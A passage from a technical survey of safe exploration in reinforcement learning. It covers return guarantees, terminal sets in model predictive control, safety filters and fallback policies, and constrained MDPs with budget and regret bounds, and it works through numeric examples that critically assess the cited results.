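C is safe to stand on, but the agent may not go there yet, because the only way back leads through D, which might be unsafe. The agent instead goes to B and takes measurements. Suppose they show that the value at B is at least 1.3. D is one move from B, so its value is at least 0.3, and it joins the pessimistic set. C joins at the same time because its way back is now safe, even though the agent has visited neither square.

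Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their 2016 algorithm never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. They tested it on a Martian crater in the area Moldovan and Abbeel had used, but with 1-metre grid squares instead of 20-metre ones. In 525 rounds, the algorithm explored more than 80% of the safely reachable ground. A version without the return condition quickly got stuck. A version without the safety condition drove into the crater and attempted an unsafe move.

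In this test, the agent used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. Turchetta and colleagues explain that these intervals are meant to provide safety in each round rather than over the whole run, and that Moldovan and Abbeel make the same assumption. The risk of an error somewhere in a long run can therefore be much higher than the risk in a single round.

An agent that maps every safe state may waste time on states it has no reason to visit. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) lets an ordinary, unsafe learning algorithm propose a target from the optimistic set, and the agent then measures only what it needs to determine whether the target is safe. The method also expands the safe set repeatedly, until it stops growing, before the agent takes its next measurement. If each state in a chain of 100 is enough to certify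 the next, the older method needs 99 rounds to certify the whole chain, and the new one needs one.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) add a second phase, in which the agent stops expanding the pessimistic set and looks for the most rewarding policy inside it. The agent can start this phase early if the policy that looks best under optimistic estimates already leads into the interior of the set. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) uses a set of permitted state-action pairs instead of states, and proves that the agent can always return from them to the original safe set.

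### Cheaper computation

The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the measurements multiplies it by eight. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The computer stores a few running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby states. The computation per measurement therefore stays the same however long the run lasts.

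The confidence intervals are cruder, however. The average includes measurements from neighbouring states, whose true values may differ, and more data does not remove this error. If β is the remaining error for each state, the final policy may fall short of the best safe policy by up to 2β/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward. In the experiments, β has to be above 0.08 and γ is 0.99, so this bound is above 16, equivalent to losing 0.16 at every step. The bound grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so the same measurements give a weaker guarantee for an agent that puts more weight on distant rewards.

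Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm with the one by Wachi and Sui on Martian terrain. The new algorithm took 0.79 seconds for the exploration phase instead of 10.73, and 35 seconds for the later phase instead of 76. It never broke the safety rule, while the older one did so once. They also report that it certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674. The figure of 1,979 must be wrong or refer to a different map, because the 40-by-40 grid they describe has only 1,600 squares, a sixth of them unsafe. The reduction in computing time is more credible, and it agrees with their results on an artificial grid.

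The new algorithm needs more rounds of exploration to expand its safe set. This matters little in a simulation, but a real rover might take minutes to drive to the next measurement, which would outweigh the ten seconds saved on computation.

### Random movement

A planned route back does not guarantee that a rover can return if it can skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2019 method to random movement. The extended method starts with the states that look safe to stand on. It keeps a state only if some action there might bring the agent closer to the known safe set and cannot take it outside the remaining states. Removing one state may disqualify others, so the method repeats the test until it removes no more states. From any remaining state, the agent is certain to get back eventually, although skids may make the journey longer. Before the agent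 heads for a new state, every state it might skid into on the way must also have passed the test.

In a test with 80 runs on eight maps, the robot had only a 35% chance of moving to the intended square and otherwise slid to one of two diagonal squares. The new method reached the goal in all 80 runs without a safety violation. The 2019 method, modified to check the next intended square before moving, succeeded in 35% of runs and broke the safety rule in the other 65%.

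The robot's return can be guaranteed here because a skid can take it only to a neighbouring square. If every move had even a tiny chance of ending in a distant crater, return could not be guaranteed from any state. Moldovan and Abbeel gave this as their reason for choosing a δ below 1.

For continuous spaces, where the robot can be at any point, not only on a grid, Shinde and colleagues drop the return condition because tracking the sets becomes too difficult. The robot still checks that it is likely to arrive safely, but it may get stuck. Over 425 runs, it reached the goal in 70% and violated safety in 7%, compared with 42% and 50% for the older method. In the other 23%, it stayed safe but did not reach the goal. A variant that lowers its safety standard whenever it finds nowhere to go succeeded in 88% of runs and violated safety in 10%. Control engineers often replace the return condition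 with a terminal set, a set of known safe states in which every plan has to end.

In a further simulation, a robot arm had to push its way past containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. The return guarantee does not hold in this setting, because a moved container may block a path that was free before. Depending on the assumed level of randomness, the arm succeeded in 76% or 82% of 55 runs, with violations in 0% or 4%. The older approach succeeded in 36% and had violations in 51%.

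### One-way doors

An agent that must always be able to return never takes an irreversible action, however good the result would be. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) contrasts a broken glass with cream mixed into coffee. Nobody can undo either, but people mix in the cream on purpose. An irreversible action does no harm if the states after it are as rewarding as the ones before.

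The δ-safe rule treats these cases the same. If the trap in the earlier illustration were a region where the agent earned twice as much as at home, its chance of return at γ = 0.999 would still be 0.09, and the rule with δ = 0.8 would still forbid the policy. Guarantees of near-optimal reward do not show this loss. Murali and colleagues, for example, compare their agent only with the best policy inside the safe region, so they don't count the reward it loses by never leaving that region.

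Even an agent that accepts some risk may still never go through a one-way door. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, a plan to go through the door 16 steps from now is δ-safe, because the agent will probably be recalled before then. But an agent that reapplies the rule at every step can never carry out this plan, because when it reaches the door, going through would leave it only a 10% chance of being recalled in time.

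The best reply is that an exploring agent usually can't tell a good irreversible action from a bad one in advance. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the two actions look the same until the agent has taken one of them, and then it can't go back. A rule that forbids both actions gives up heaven to avoid hell, which is reasonable for someone who cares more about avoiding hell. This reply is weaker when there is good evidence about where the actions lead, for example from a map or from other agents.

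A less strict rule could require the agent to be able to recover its lost reward instead of its old position. It would permit the cream and forbid the broken glass. However, the agent would have to estimate how rewarding the states on the other side are before visiting them, and that estimate would have to be right the first time.

Another reply is to have a human undo what the agent cannot. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot arm that has pushed an object out of its reach can call a human to put it back. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which each call uses up part of a budget, and training ends when the budget runs out. The agent can then explore states from which it could not return alone, as long as the human can undo the damage, which may be impossible after a helicopter crash.

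## The view that every plan must end in a known safe state

A parked car or a landed drone can stay as it is without coming to harm. An agent that always has a short, checked route to a state like that does not have to predict the distant future or be able to return to its starting point. For example, a drone could cross a ridge that it cannot climb back over, as long as it has a checked route to a safe landing field on the far side.

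### Why short plans can keep an agent safe for ever

Control engineers build the requirement of a known safe final state into a method called model predictive control. The controller simulates many sequences of H actions and picks the best one that breaks no constraint. It carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again from there. Replanning corrects small prediction errors, but each plan still covers only H steps, and a disaster may occur soon after the last one.

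Suppose a boat is exploring a river above a waterfall. The harbour is at position 0 and the waterfall is at position 15. From positions 0 to 8, the boat can move up to two positions upstream or four downstream per step, or hold its place. From position 9 onwards, the current carries it at least one position downstream per step, even at full power. A controller with a planning horizon of H = 3 that only checks for the waterfall would let the boat move from position 8 to position 9, because at full power it would be no further than position 11 two steps later, even though it could no longer avoid eventually going over the waterfall.

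The solution is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, here the harbour, where the boat can moor. With H = 3, the boat may go from the harbour to position 4, because it can then return through position 2. At position 4, it looks for a new three-step plan that ends in the harbour. It could, for instance, hold its place for one step to take measurements and then return. If it finds no new plan, it can follow the last two steps of the old one and stay moored for a third, which is also a valid three-step plan.

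The same argument works for any H. After the agent takes the first action of a valid plan, the other H − 1 actions still lead to the terminal set, and a known safe controller can keep the agent there for one more step. A valid plan at one step therefore guarantees a valid plan at every later step. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. It makes a finite look-ahead sufficient for permanent safety, provided that the model predicts the H steps correctly and the safe controller can hold the agent in the terminal set.

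A safety filter applies this rule to an agent that learns by some other method. The agent proposes an action, and the filter searches for a valid plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. The filter can use any route to the terminal set, while model predictive shielding can use only the route its fixed backup policy would take.

### The region that the agent can explore

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, use a recursion to describe the states from which valid plans exist. In a slightly simplified form, it reads:

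K₀ = the terminal set

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ together with all permitted states from which some action is certain to lead into Kₙ₋₁

K_H is the H-step controllable set. It contains every state from which the agent can reach the terminal set in at most H steps without breaking a constraint. For the boat, the recursion gives:

| n | Positions in Kₙ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 |
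| 4 or more | 0 to 8 |

A controller with look-ahead H can find a valid plan only from states in K_H, so exploration is limited to K_H. An agent that starts in the terminal set stays slightly further inside K_H, because moving to a new state uses one of its H steps. With H = 3, the boat gets only as far as position 4, although it could return from position 6 if it started there.

The region grows if the terminal set grows. After each episode, Frauenknecht and colleagues add to this set the states along all plans that met the constraints. Each of these states has a checked route to the old terminal set, so it is also a safe place for a plan to end. After its first trip, the boat can add positions 0 to 4. On the second trip, it only has to be able to get back to position 4, so with H = 3 it can go as far as position 8. Two trips with H = 3 cover as much of the river as one trip with H = 5.

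This expansion assumes that the model never gets worse, so a route the agent has checked in one episode is still valid in the next. In their experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues also use a convex approximation of the terminal set because the exact set is awkward to search. They acknowledge that this is less rigorous. For example, a convex region that surrounds an obstacle also includes the obstacle.

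### An early controller that learns

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues give an early method for agents that still have to learn how they move. The controller starts with a rough physical model and estimates the model's errors with a Gaussian process. At each step it predicts an ellipsoid that contains the true next state with high probability, rather than a single state. Each later prediction has to allow for every state in the previous ellipsoid, so uncertainty builds up over the simulated steps. A plan is valid only if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one fits entirely inside the terminal set of known safe states. The plan can include corrections that steer the agent back towards the centre of each ellipsoid, which keeps the ellipsoids smaller.

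Because the model is uncertain, Koller and colleagues can't prove that the search will find a new valid plan at every step, so the algorithm stores the last valid one. If a search fails, the agent takes the next action of the stored plan and adds the safe controller to the end of that plan. Koller and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never breaks a constraint during its whole run. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the risk at each step.

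Koller and colleagues tested look-aheads of different lengths, H, on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to keep from falling over. In each of 300 rounds, the algorithm chose a starting state and an action about which the model was uncertain, on the condition that the pendulum could then get back to the terminal set within the look-ahead. With H = 1, it could only test states one step outside the terminal set and soon stopped learning much. H = 4 gave the best results. With H = 5, exploration was too cautious because the last ellipsoid became too large. Longer look-aheads generally collected less information at first but overtook shorter ones once the model had improved, so Koller and colleagues suggest adjusting H during the run.

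They also argue that safety and performance need different planning horizons. A racing car can brake to a modest speed fairly quickly, but the effect of steering before a bend appears only after it. Their controller therefore plans two trajectories, one that leads back to the terminal set and a typically longer one for estimating performance. The two trajectories must share at least their first action.

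Planning for safety and reward together avoids a problem with safety filters that ignore the agent's task. For example, an agent at position 0 can stay or move one position left or right. It would earn 2 per step at position −1, 1 per step at position 1 and nothing elsewhere, but position −1 is unsafe. The agent proposes to move left. The closest safe action is to stay, so the filter keeps the agent at position 0 forever, earning nothing. A controller that considers both safety and reward would move right and earn 1 per step.

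### Exploring without resets

In the pendulum test, the algorithm could choose a new starting state for every round. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can also learn the dynamics (how its actions change its state) in one continuous run.

The agent keeps a set of all models consistent with its data. A plan counts as safe only if it meets the constraints and ends in the terminal set under every model in this set. Among the safe plans, the agent picks one that leads to a poorly understood state under at least one model. That model could be wrong, so the agent may never reach the state, but it learns something either way. If it gets close, it takes the planned measurement. If it ends up far away, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the route, and the agent has just collected data there.

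The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the agent knows a limit on their complexity, which ensures that the true model is in the set of plausible models with high probability. Random disturbances must stay within a known bound. The agent must start in a terminal set that is safe under every plausible model, and it must be able to move between any two states in that set within ΔH steps. This last condition excludes the drone that crosses a ridge, because it could not get back from the second landing field to the first.

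Each round of exploration lasts H′ = H + ΔH steps. With high probability, the agent never breaks a constraint and finishes exploring after at most n* rounds, or n*H′ steps. The number n* is the largest integer n that satisfies

n/(βₙΓₙ) ≤ 8H′ / (ε² · log(1 + H′/σ²)).

Here ε is the model uncertainty above which a measurement counts as informative, and σ describes the size of the random disturbances. Γₙ is the most information the agent could gain in n rounds, and βₙ sets the width of its confidence intervals. The proof assumes that βₙΓₙ grows more slowly than n, which makes n* finite. If βₙΓₙ stayed roughly constant, halving ε would quadruple the number of rounds.

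By the end, the agent has learned enough to carry out essentially every H-step policy that is safe with a small margin, though it may need a few extra steps to reach the right starting state. Disturbances limit how small this margin can be. The agent also does not learn safe policies that it can reach only through unsafe ones. For example, a motorcyclist may be able to stop before a ditch or jump it at full speed, but will land in it at any speed in between. A learner that starts slowly and always stays safe will therefore never discover the jump.

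The bound also depends on whether small deviations grow. If each step can multiply a deviation by 1.1, ten steps can multiply it by 2.6 and fifty steps by 117, so the agent needs much more precise measurements to predict where a long plan will end. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bound grows exponentially with the look-ahead in such systems. The bound grows only polynomially in systems that damp deviations.

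An agent with only one task does not need to learn everything about the dynamics. A second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore compares the highest reward that any plausible model allows with a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the agent can already obtain safely, and stops exploring once the gap is small. While exploring, it replans as soon as it has taken an informative measurement. It always keeps a route to the terminal set available but does not have to follow it, which saves time. Prajapat and colleagues prove that SageDynX stops within the same n* rounds and finds a policy close to the best safe one. This guarantee covers rewards over only H steps, whereas the safety guarantee covers the whole run.

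Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of measurements that any algorithm needs. For very smooth dynamics, the lower and upper bounds both contain the factor 1/ε², where ε now stands for the permitted shortfall in reward. For a state with n components, the lower bound also contains the factor (log 1/ε)^(n/2) and the upper bound (log 1/ε)^(2n). They conclude that their exploration strategy is close to optimal. But with six components and ε = 0.01, the logarithmic factors are about 100 and 90 million, so the bounds don't rule out an algorithm that needs far fewer measurements.

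In simulation, SageDynX steered a drone along a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances and drove a car around a track. Prajapat and colleagues measured regret as the distance from where a controller with perfect knowledge would have been. Over ten runs per task, SageDynX's regret was about a tenth that of two alternatives. One never learned, and the other explored for 500 steps with the drone or 1,000 with the car before starting the task. Computing the car's next sequence of controls took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

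The method still has to compute all the states that the agent might reach under any plausible model. Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, avoid this heavy computation by treating only the last layer of a neural network as uncertain. In a simulated district heating system, their controller saved about as much money as one with full knowledge of the system. Their approach relies on the strong assumption that everything before the last layer is already correct.

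### Falling back on a trusted policy

A safe starting point can also consist of policies instead of states. In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the agent begins with some policies known to be safe. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy it expects to learn the most from, which gradually reveals more safe policies. After that, it maximizes reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the safety requirement and the final policy is nearly as good as the best one within reach. In pendulum and cart-pole tests, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during learning, while a version that relied on its average predictions did, but ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward. The theorem does not limit how poorly the agent may perform during the first phase.

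Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, remove the separate exploration phase. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs one cautious policy, called the prior policy, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. Unsafe events have a cost, such as 1 for each collision, and the expected discounted cost of an episode must not exceed a budget b. Before each action, the agent checks whether

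cost so far + γ^t · Q(s, a) < b,

where t is the number of steps since the start of the episode. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a in state s and following the prior policy for ever after. If the condition holds, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, for example, the agent may take an action whose discounted estimate is 3, but not one whose estimate is 5.

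The prior policy has the same role as the terminal set, because the agent acts only if it could finish the episode safely under the prior policy. The check doesn't simulate a fixed number of steps, since Q covers the whole future, but the effective horizon still matters. Q includes a penalty for uncertainty at every future step, and the penalty's weight is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), which rises from 99 to 999 when γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The penalties also add up over an effective horizon that is ten times as long, so if the model is equally uncertain everywhere, the safety margin becomes about a hundred times as large.

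SOOPER trains its policy in a learned simulation, and each simulated run ends where the prior policy would have taken over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. This teaches it to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely do better itself, without anyone having to choose a separate penalty for takeovers. The agent also gets a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, so it keeps discovering new safe behaviour while it works on the task.

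The guarantees again assume smooth dynamics and valid error estimates, here with normally distributed disturbances. The prior policy must meet the budget under every model that the initial knowledge allows. Its expected cost in every state must also be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This condition is demanding because it includes states that the prior policy would never visit.

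Under these assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the budget and the regret over M episodes is at most of the order

Γ^(7/2) · √M,

where Γ is the most information that the agent could gain over the run. Regret here compares the agent with the best policy that meets the budget, and it counts losses during exploration as well as afterwards. The bound is sublinear only if Γ^(7/2) grows more slowly than √M. This is the case for very smooth dynamics, where Γ grows like a power of log M. If Γ grew as fast as M^(1/7), the bound would be no better than M and would guarantee nothing.

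In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies with slightly wrong physics, then let the agents learn with the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in all five, and its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every competing method that also met the budget. It also controlled a pole on a cart from small greyscale images, and learned on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Over five training runs on the car, its reward rose to roughly double the prior policy's, and the average cost stayed within the budget.

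Further tests show where the improvement comes from. When simulated runs did not end at takeovers, the agent kept incurring high costs because nothing in its training discouraged it from triggering the prior policy. In a navigation task with a smaller goal than the prior policy had trained on, an agent that used this policy as both its starting point and its fallback learned quickly. With braking as the fallback instead, it remained safe but learned more slowly. Agents trained from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

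SOOPER still relies on resets between episodes. Its budget also limits only the expected cost, so a single episode can include a serious collision. Wendl and colleagues list strict limits on individual states and learning without resets as open problems. Prajapat and colleagues offer both, but their method requires more computation and has no bound on regret over the whole run.

### When the safe set or the error bounds are wrong

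The argument for permanent safety assumes that the known safe state or policy really is safe. If it isn't, every plan that relies on it is dangerous, however accurate the predictions are. Experiments don't always test this assumption. Koller and colleagues, for instance, derived their safe controller and terminal set from the true equations of the pendulum, although the agent was supposed to be learning them.

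Prajapat and colleagues suggest finding a terminal set around an equilibrium point by sampling many plausible models and looking for a region where one controller works for all of them. Koller and colleagues relax the requirement slightly by letting their agent leave the terminal set under the safe controller, as long as it never breaks a constraint. As and colleagues consider it unrealistic to guarantee safety without any prior knowledge. In their image-based tasks, ActSafe first collected data for 200,000 steps during which violations did not count, as if someone were supervising it. Even after this warm-up, it exceeded the safety limit once in a navigation task with sparse rewards.

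Error bounds that are too wide keep the agent safe but may leave it without any valid plan for exploring beyond the terminal set. Bounds that are too narrow are dangerous because the agent may end up outside the predicted region and miss the terminal set. The stored plan then offers no protection, since it relied on the same predictions. The planner makes this worse by searching for the plan with the best predicted outcome, which may look good only because the model is wrong there.

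Frauenknecht and colleagues address this by adding a constraint to their filter, which permits a plan only where its several neural networks largely agree. They checked the predictions on a simulated cart-pole, and in 100,000 runs the true states stayed inside the predicted regions. In this test, however, they assumed they knew how strong the disturbances were and how quickly the dynamics could change, which engineers often don't know.

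For the learning experiments, they used a simpler calculation and acknowledged that it breaks the formal guarantees. When the filter finds no valid plan, it resorts to a backup scheme and treats the constraints as penalties. On simulated pendulum, cart-pole and drone tasks, the filter still led to far fewer violations than an earlier filter based on the same kind of networks, and the agents using it earned about as much reward as agents without a filter. Koller and colleagues also departed from their theory, using a fixed width of two standard deviations because they considered the theoretical confidence intervals too cautious.

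Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with disturbances that do not match the theory. They added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, although the prior policies had trained without such errors. SOOPER still met its budget in all tasks. They attribute this to the caution of the prior policies, so a less cautious policy might not have left enough room for the errors.

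## The view that harm should be held to a budget

SOOPER, the last method above, allows some damage as long as the expected total stays within a budget. For many kinds of harm, this is more sensible than forbidding every failure. A robot's joints wear a little with every movement, so a rule against all wear would stop it from moving at all. A delivery robot that must never touch a wall can't try a narrow passage where it might scrape one, even if the passage would save an hour every day. With a budget for scrapes, it can try the passage and learn whether it fits through cleanly.

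### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second signal, cost, alongside the reward. The agent looks for the policy that solves

maximize expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ b,

where b is the budget. Suppose the delivery robot chooses between two routes in each episode. The fast route earns 10 but causes scrapes with an expected cost of 4, and the slow route earns 6 and causes none. If the budget is 1, the robot does best by choosing at random and taking the fast route with probability 1/4. Its expected cost is then exactly 1 and its expected reward is 7. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but here the fast route alone breaks the budget and the slow route alone leaves it unused.

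The slack, ζ, is the amount by which the safest policy stays below the budget. In this example it is 1. Slack largely determines how hard it is to learn within a budget.

### From a budget to a number of steps

Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, turn a budget into a limit on the number of steps an agent may take in unknown states. Their algorithm, E4, treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to predict the results.

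In a known state, the agent first looks for an exploitation policy, which collects reward without leaving the known states. If that policy is nearly as good as the best policy within the budget, the agent follows it. Otherwise, some of the missing reward must lie outside the known states. Bossens and Bishop prove that, in this case, an exploration policy exists that meets the budget and has a guaranteed minimum chance of reaching an unknown state.

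In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Before each step, it calculates the cost of returning to known states with an escape policy, assuming that every step in unknown territory has the maximum cost and that actions have the worst results compatible with its data. It turns back while the cost of returning still fits within the budget. It then follows a cautious policy in the known states for a while, so that the costs of several excursions don't accumulate.

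In Bossens and Bishop's example, each step costs at most 1 and γ is 0.98, so an agent that did the maximum harm forever would have a total discounted cost of 50. The budget is 25, and the tolerance for errors in the totals is 1. Discounted costs after step 196 add up to less than 1, so the agent plans 196 steps ahead. The diameter is 3 steps, and trying something out takes one more, so a visit to unknown territory needs a cost allowance of 4. The cautious policy costs at most 4 over 196 steps, and therefore at most 5 in total.

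The budget has to hold from every state the agent passes through, because otherwise the agent could keep postponing harm. In the worst case, the count starts at the beginning of a cautious phase:

| Part of the cycle | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Cautious phase of 196 steps | 4 |
| Exploration policy in known states | 12 |
| Visit to unknown states, including the escape | 4 |
| Next cautious phase and everything after it | 5 |
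| Total | 25 |

Bossens and Bishop calculate the 12 as 25 − 2 × 5 − 4 + 1. They subtract 5 for each of two cautious phases and 4 for one visit, then add 1 back because what follows the first cautious phase already has its own allowance. When the agent plans with its model, it may use only 10 of the 12, because one unit is reserved for errors in the model and another for costs beyond step 196.

The allowance of 4 for unknown states is a minimum, and an agent that has used little of its budget on the way there has more left. In the example, the agent reaches an unknown state after nine steps, some of which incur a cost, and has 17.53 left for its visit. This is enough for 21 steps at the maximum cost. The agent reserves 3 of those steps for the way back and can use the other 18 to explore.

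A longer effective horizon can use up this allowance. If γ rises to 0.99, the agent has to plan 461 steps ahead. If the cautious policy causes as much harm per step as before, a cautious phase causes about 9.4 units of harm instead of 4. The same subtraction leaves only about 1.2 units for exploration in known states, less than the 2 the agent needs for errors. A budget of 25 that allowed 18 steps of exploration at γ = 0.98 may therefore allow none at γ = 0.99, unless the engineer raises it along with the horizon.

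Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, E4 stays within the budget throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. But the number of visits needed to make a state known grows with the fourth power of the product of the number of states, the planning horizon and the largest possible total. With ten states and the figures above, this comes to about 10²⁰ visits, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The proof also assumes a finite diameter, which rules out traps, and requires a cautious policy for every known state. E4 therefore controls harm in a world where the agent can always get back, but it does not solve the Heaven or Hell problem.

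### Violations that cancel out

Most learning algorithms for constrained MDPs exceed the budget in some episodes. There are two ways of adding up the excess over a run of M episodes:

weak violation = sum over episodes of (expected cost − b)

strong violation = sum over episodes of max(0, expected cost − b)

A safe episode can cancel an unsafe one under the weak definition but not under the strong definition. Researchers make the same distinction for reward, and they speak of weak and strong regret in both cases.

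Suppose the delivery robot takes the fast route in every fourth episode and the slow route in the others. It exceeds its budget of 1 by 3 in each fast episode and stays 1 below it in each slow one. After 4,000 episodes, its weak violation is 0 and its strong violation is 3,000. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving very carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one.

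Such alternation occurs in practice because the popular primal-dual algorithms train the agent to maximize reward minus a weighted penalty for harm. The weight rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when it stays below. The agent can swing between too bold and too timid forever, so that only the average of its policies meets the budget.

Müller and colleagues dampen these swings by rewarding randomness in the policy and discouraging large penalties for breaking the constraint. They tested this on a small random problem with five states and five actions, in which reward and safety conflicted. The standard algorithm kept breaking the constraint, while theirs stabilized. They chose the settings by trial and error because the ones from their theory would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

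They prove that the strong regret of their algorithm is at most of order M^0.93, for both reward and constraint violations. This was the first such result for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. The bound implies that the fraction of episodes with a violation above any fixed size tends to zero, but the decline can be extremely slow. The agent needs more than 10,000 times as many episodes to halve the bound on its average violation, whereas it would need four times as many if the regret were of order √M. Methods based on linear programming already achieve strong regret of order √M, but they are harder to scale to large problems.

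Even a bound on strong regret allows some violations during learning. Müller and colleagues argue that an agent needs further information to explore an unknown constrained MDP without violations, because otherwise it can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. They see this as a limitation of the problem, not of their algorithm.

### The price of strictness

How much more data does an agent need if its final policy may not exceed the budget at all? Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, answer this for a learner with a simulator that it can query about any action in any state. The learner has to return a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. In the relaxed version, this policy may exceed the budget by up to ε, and in the strict version it may not exceed it. For S states and A actions, leaving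 out constants and logarithms, the number of queries is

relaxed: SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

The relaxed bound is the same as for an MDP with no constraint, so the constraint requires no extra data if small violations are allowed. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the strict bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of 1/((1−γ)²ζ²) in the hardest cases.

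How this factor changes with the horizon depends on the slack, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ):

| γ | Effective horizon | Extra factor if ζ = 1 | Extra factor if ζ is a tenth of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

If the slack stays the same while the horizon grows, strictness becomes much more expensive. If the slack grows in proportion to the horizon, the relative price stays constant. The second case applies when the safest policy saves some cost at every step, such as a robot that could always drive a little more slowly. The first applies when the only saving comes from a single event, such as avoiding one risky doorway. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*

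A 2025 paper gives a strict bound for rewards and costs averaged over an endless run. The bound again contains 1/(ε²ζ²), with the slack now measured per step.

The proof by Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, shows where the extra factor comes from. To be sure of meeting the budget b despite estimation errors, the learner aims for a lower one, b − Δ. It could do this by following the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best policy otherwise. In an episode of N steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, this loses at most NΔ/ζ in reward. To keep the loss below ε, Δ has to be about εζ/N, so the learner must estimate costs to within εζ/N instead of ε. Estimates that are k times as precise need k² times as much data, which gives the factor N²/ζ². With N = 100 and ζ = 10, the learner needs about a hundred times as much data.

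Liu and colleagues reach the same bounds without a simulator, for an agent that learns from ordinary episodes. The agent needs about SAN³/ε² episodes in the relaxed version and SAN⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict one. But "zero violation" describes only the policy the agent returns, and episodes during learning may exceed the budget. The returned policy also picks at random from all the policies the agent used during learning, so some of these may exceed the budget even though their average does not.

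### Learning within the budget from the first episode

An agent can meet the budget in every episode, with high probability, if it starts with a policy known to be safe. Fallback policies provide the same kind of knowledge in continuous control. How fast the agent can learn depends on the margin d by which the starting policy stays below the budget.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a method that mixes the known policy with a promising but uncertain one. Exploration is slower when the known policy already uses most of the harm budget. Suppose the budget is 10 units of harm per episode, the known policy causes 9, and a pessimistic estimate for the new policy is 29. If the agent runs the known policy with probability 0.95 and the new one otherwise, the expected harm is at most 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 29 = 10. If the known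 policy caused only 1 unit, the agent could run the new one in 32% of episodes instead of 5%.

The largest margin that any policy achieves, ρ (the same quantity as the slack ζ), may be much greater than d. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses the mixing rule to search for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, then uses that policy as its new safe baseline while it learns to collect reward. The table compares the regret bounds over M episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. The last column uses d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes.

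| Method | Regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S-OPS, original analysis (2025) | √M/d² | 10,000,000 |
| DOPE+ (2024) | √M/d + 1/d² | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, new analysis (2026) | √M/d | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS (2026) | √M/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 11,000 |

DOPE+ assumes that rewards follow a fixed distribution, while the other methods allow them to change arbitrarily between episodes. Zuo and Stradi prove a matching lower bound for MA-OPS, which shows that the method's dependence on M, d and ρ is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The term 1/(dρ) comes from starting with a small margin. In the hardest cases, an agent that must be safe in every world it considers possible can take informative actions with a probability of only about d/ρ. Each such action provides information proportional to ρ², so the agent needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the worlds apart.

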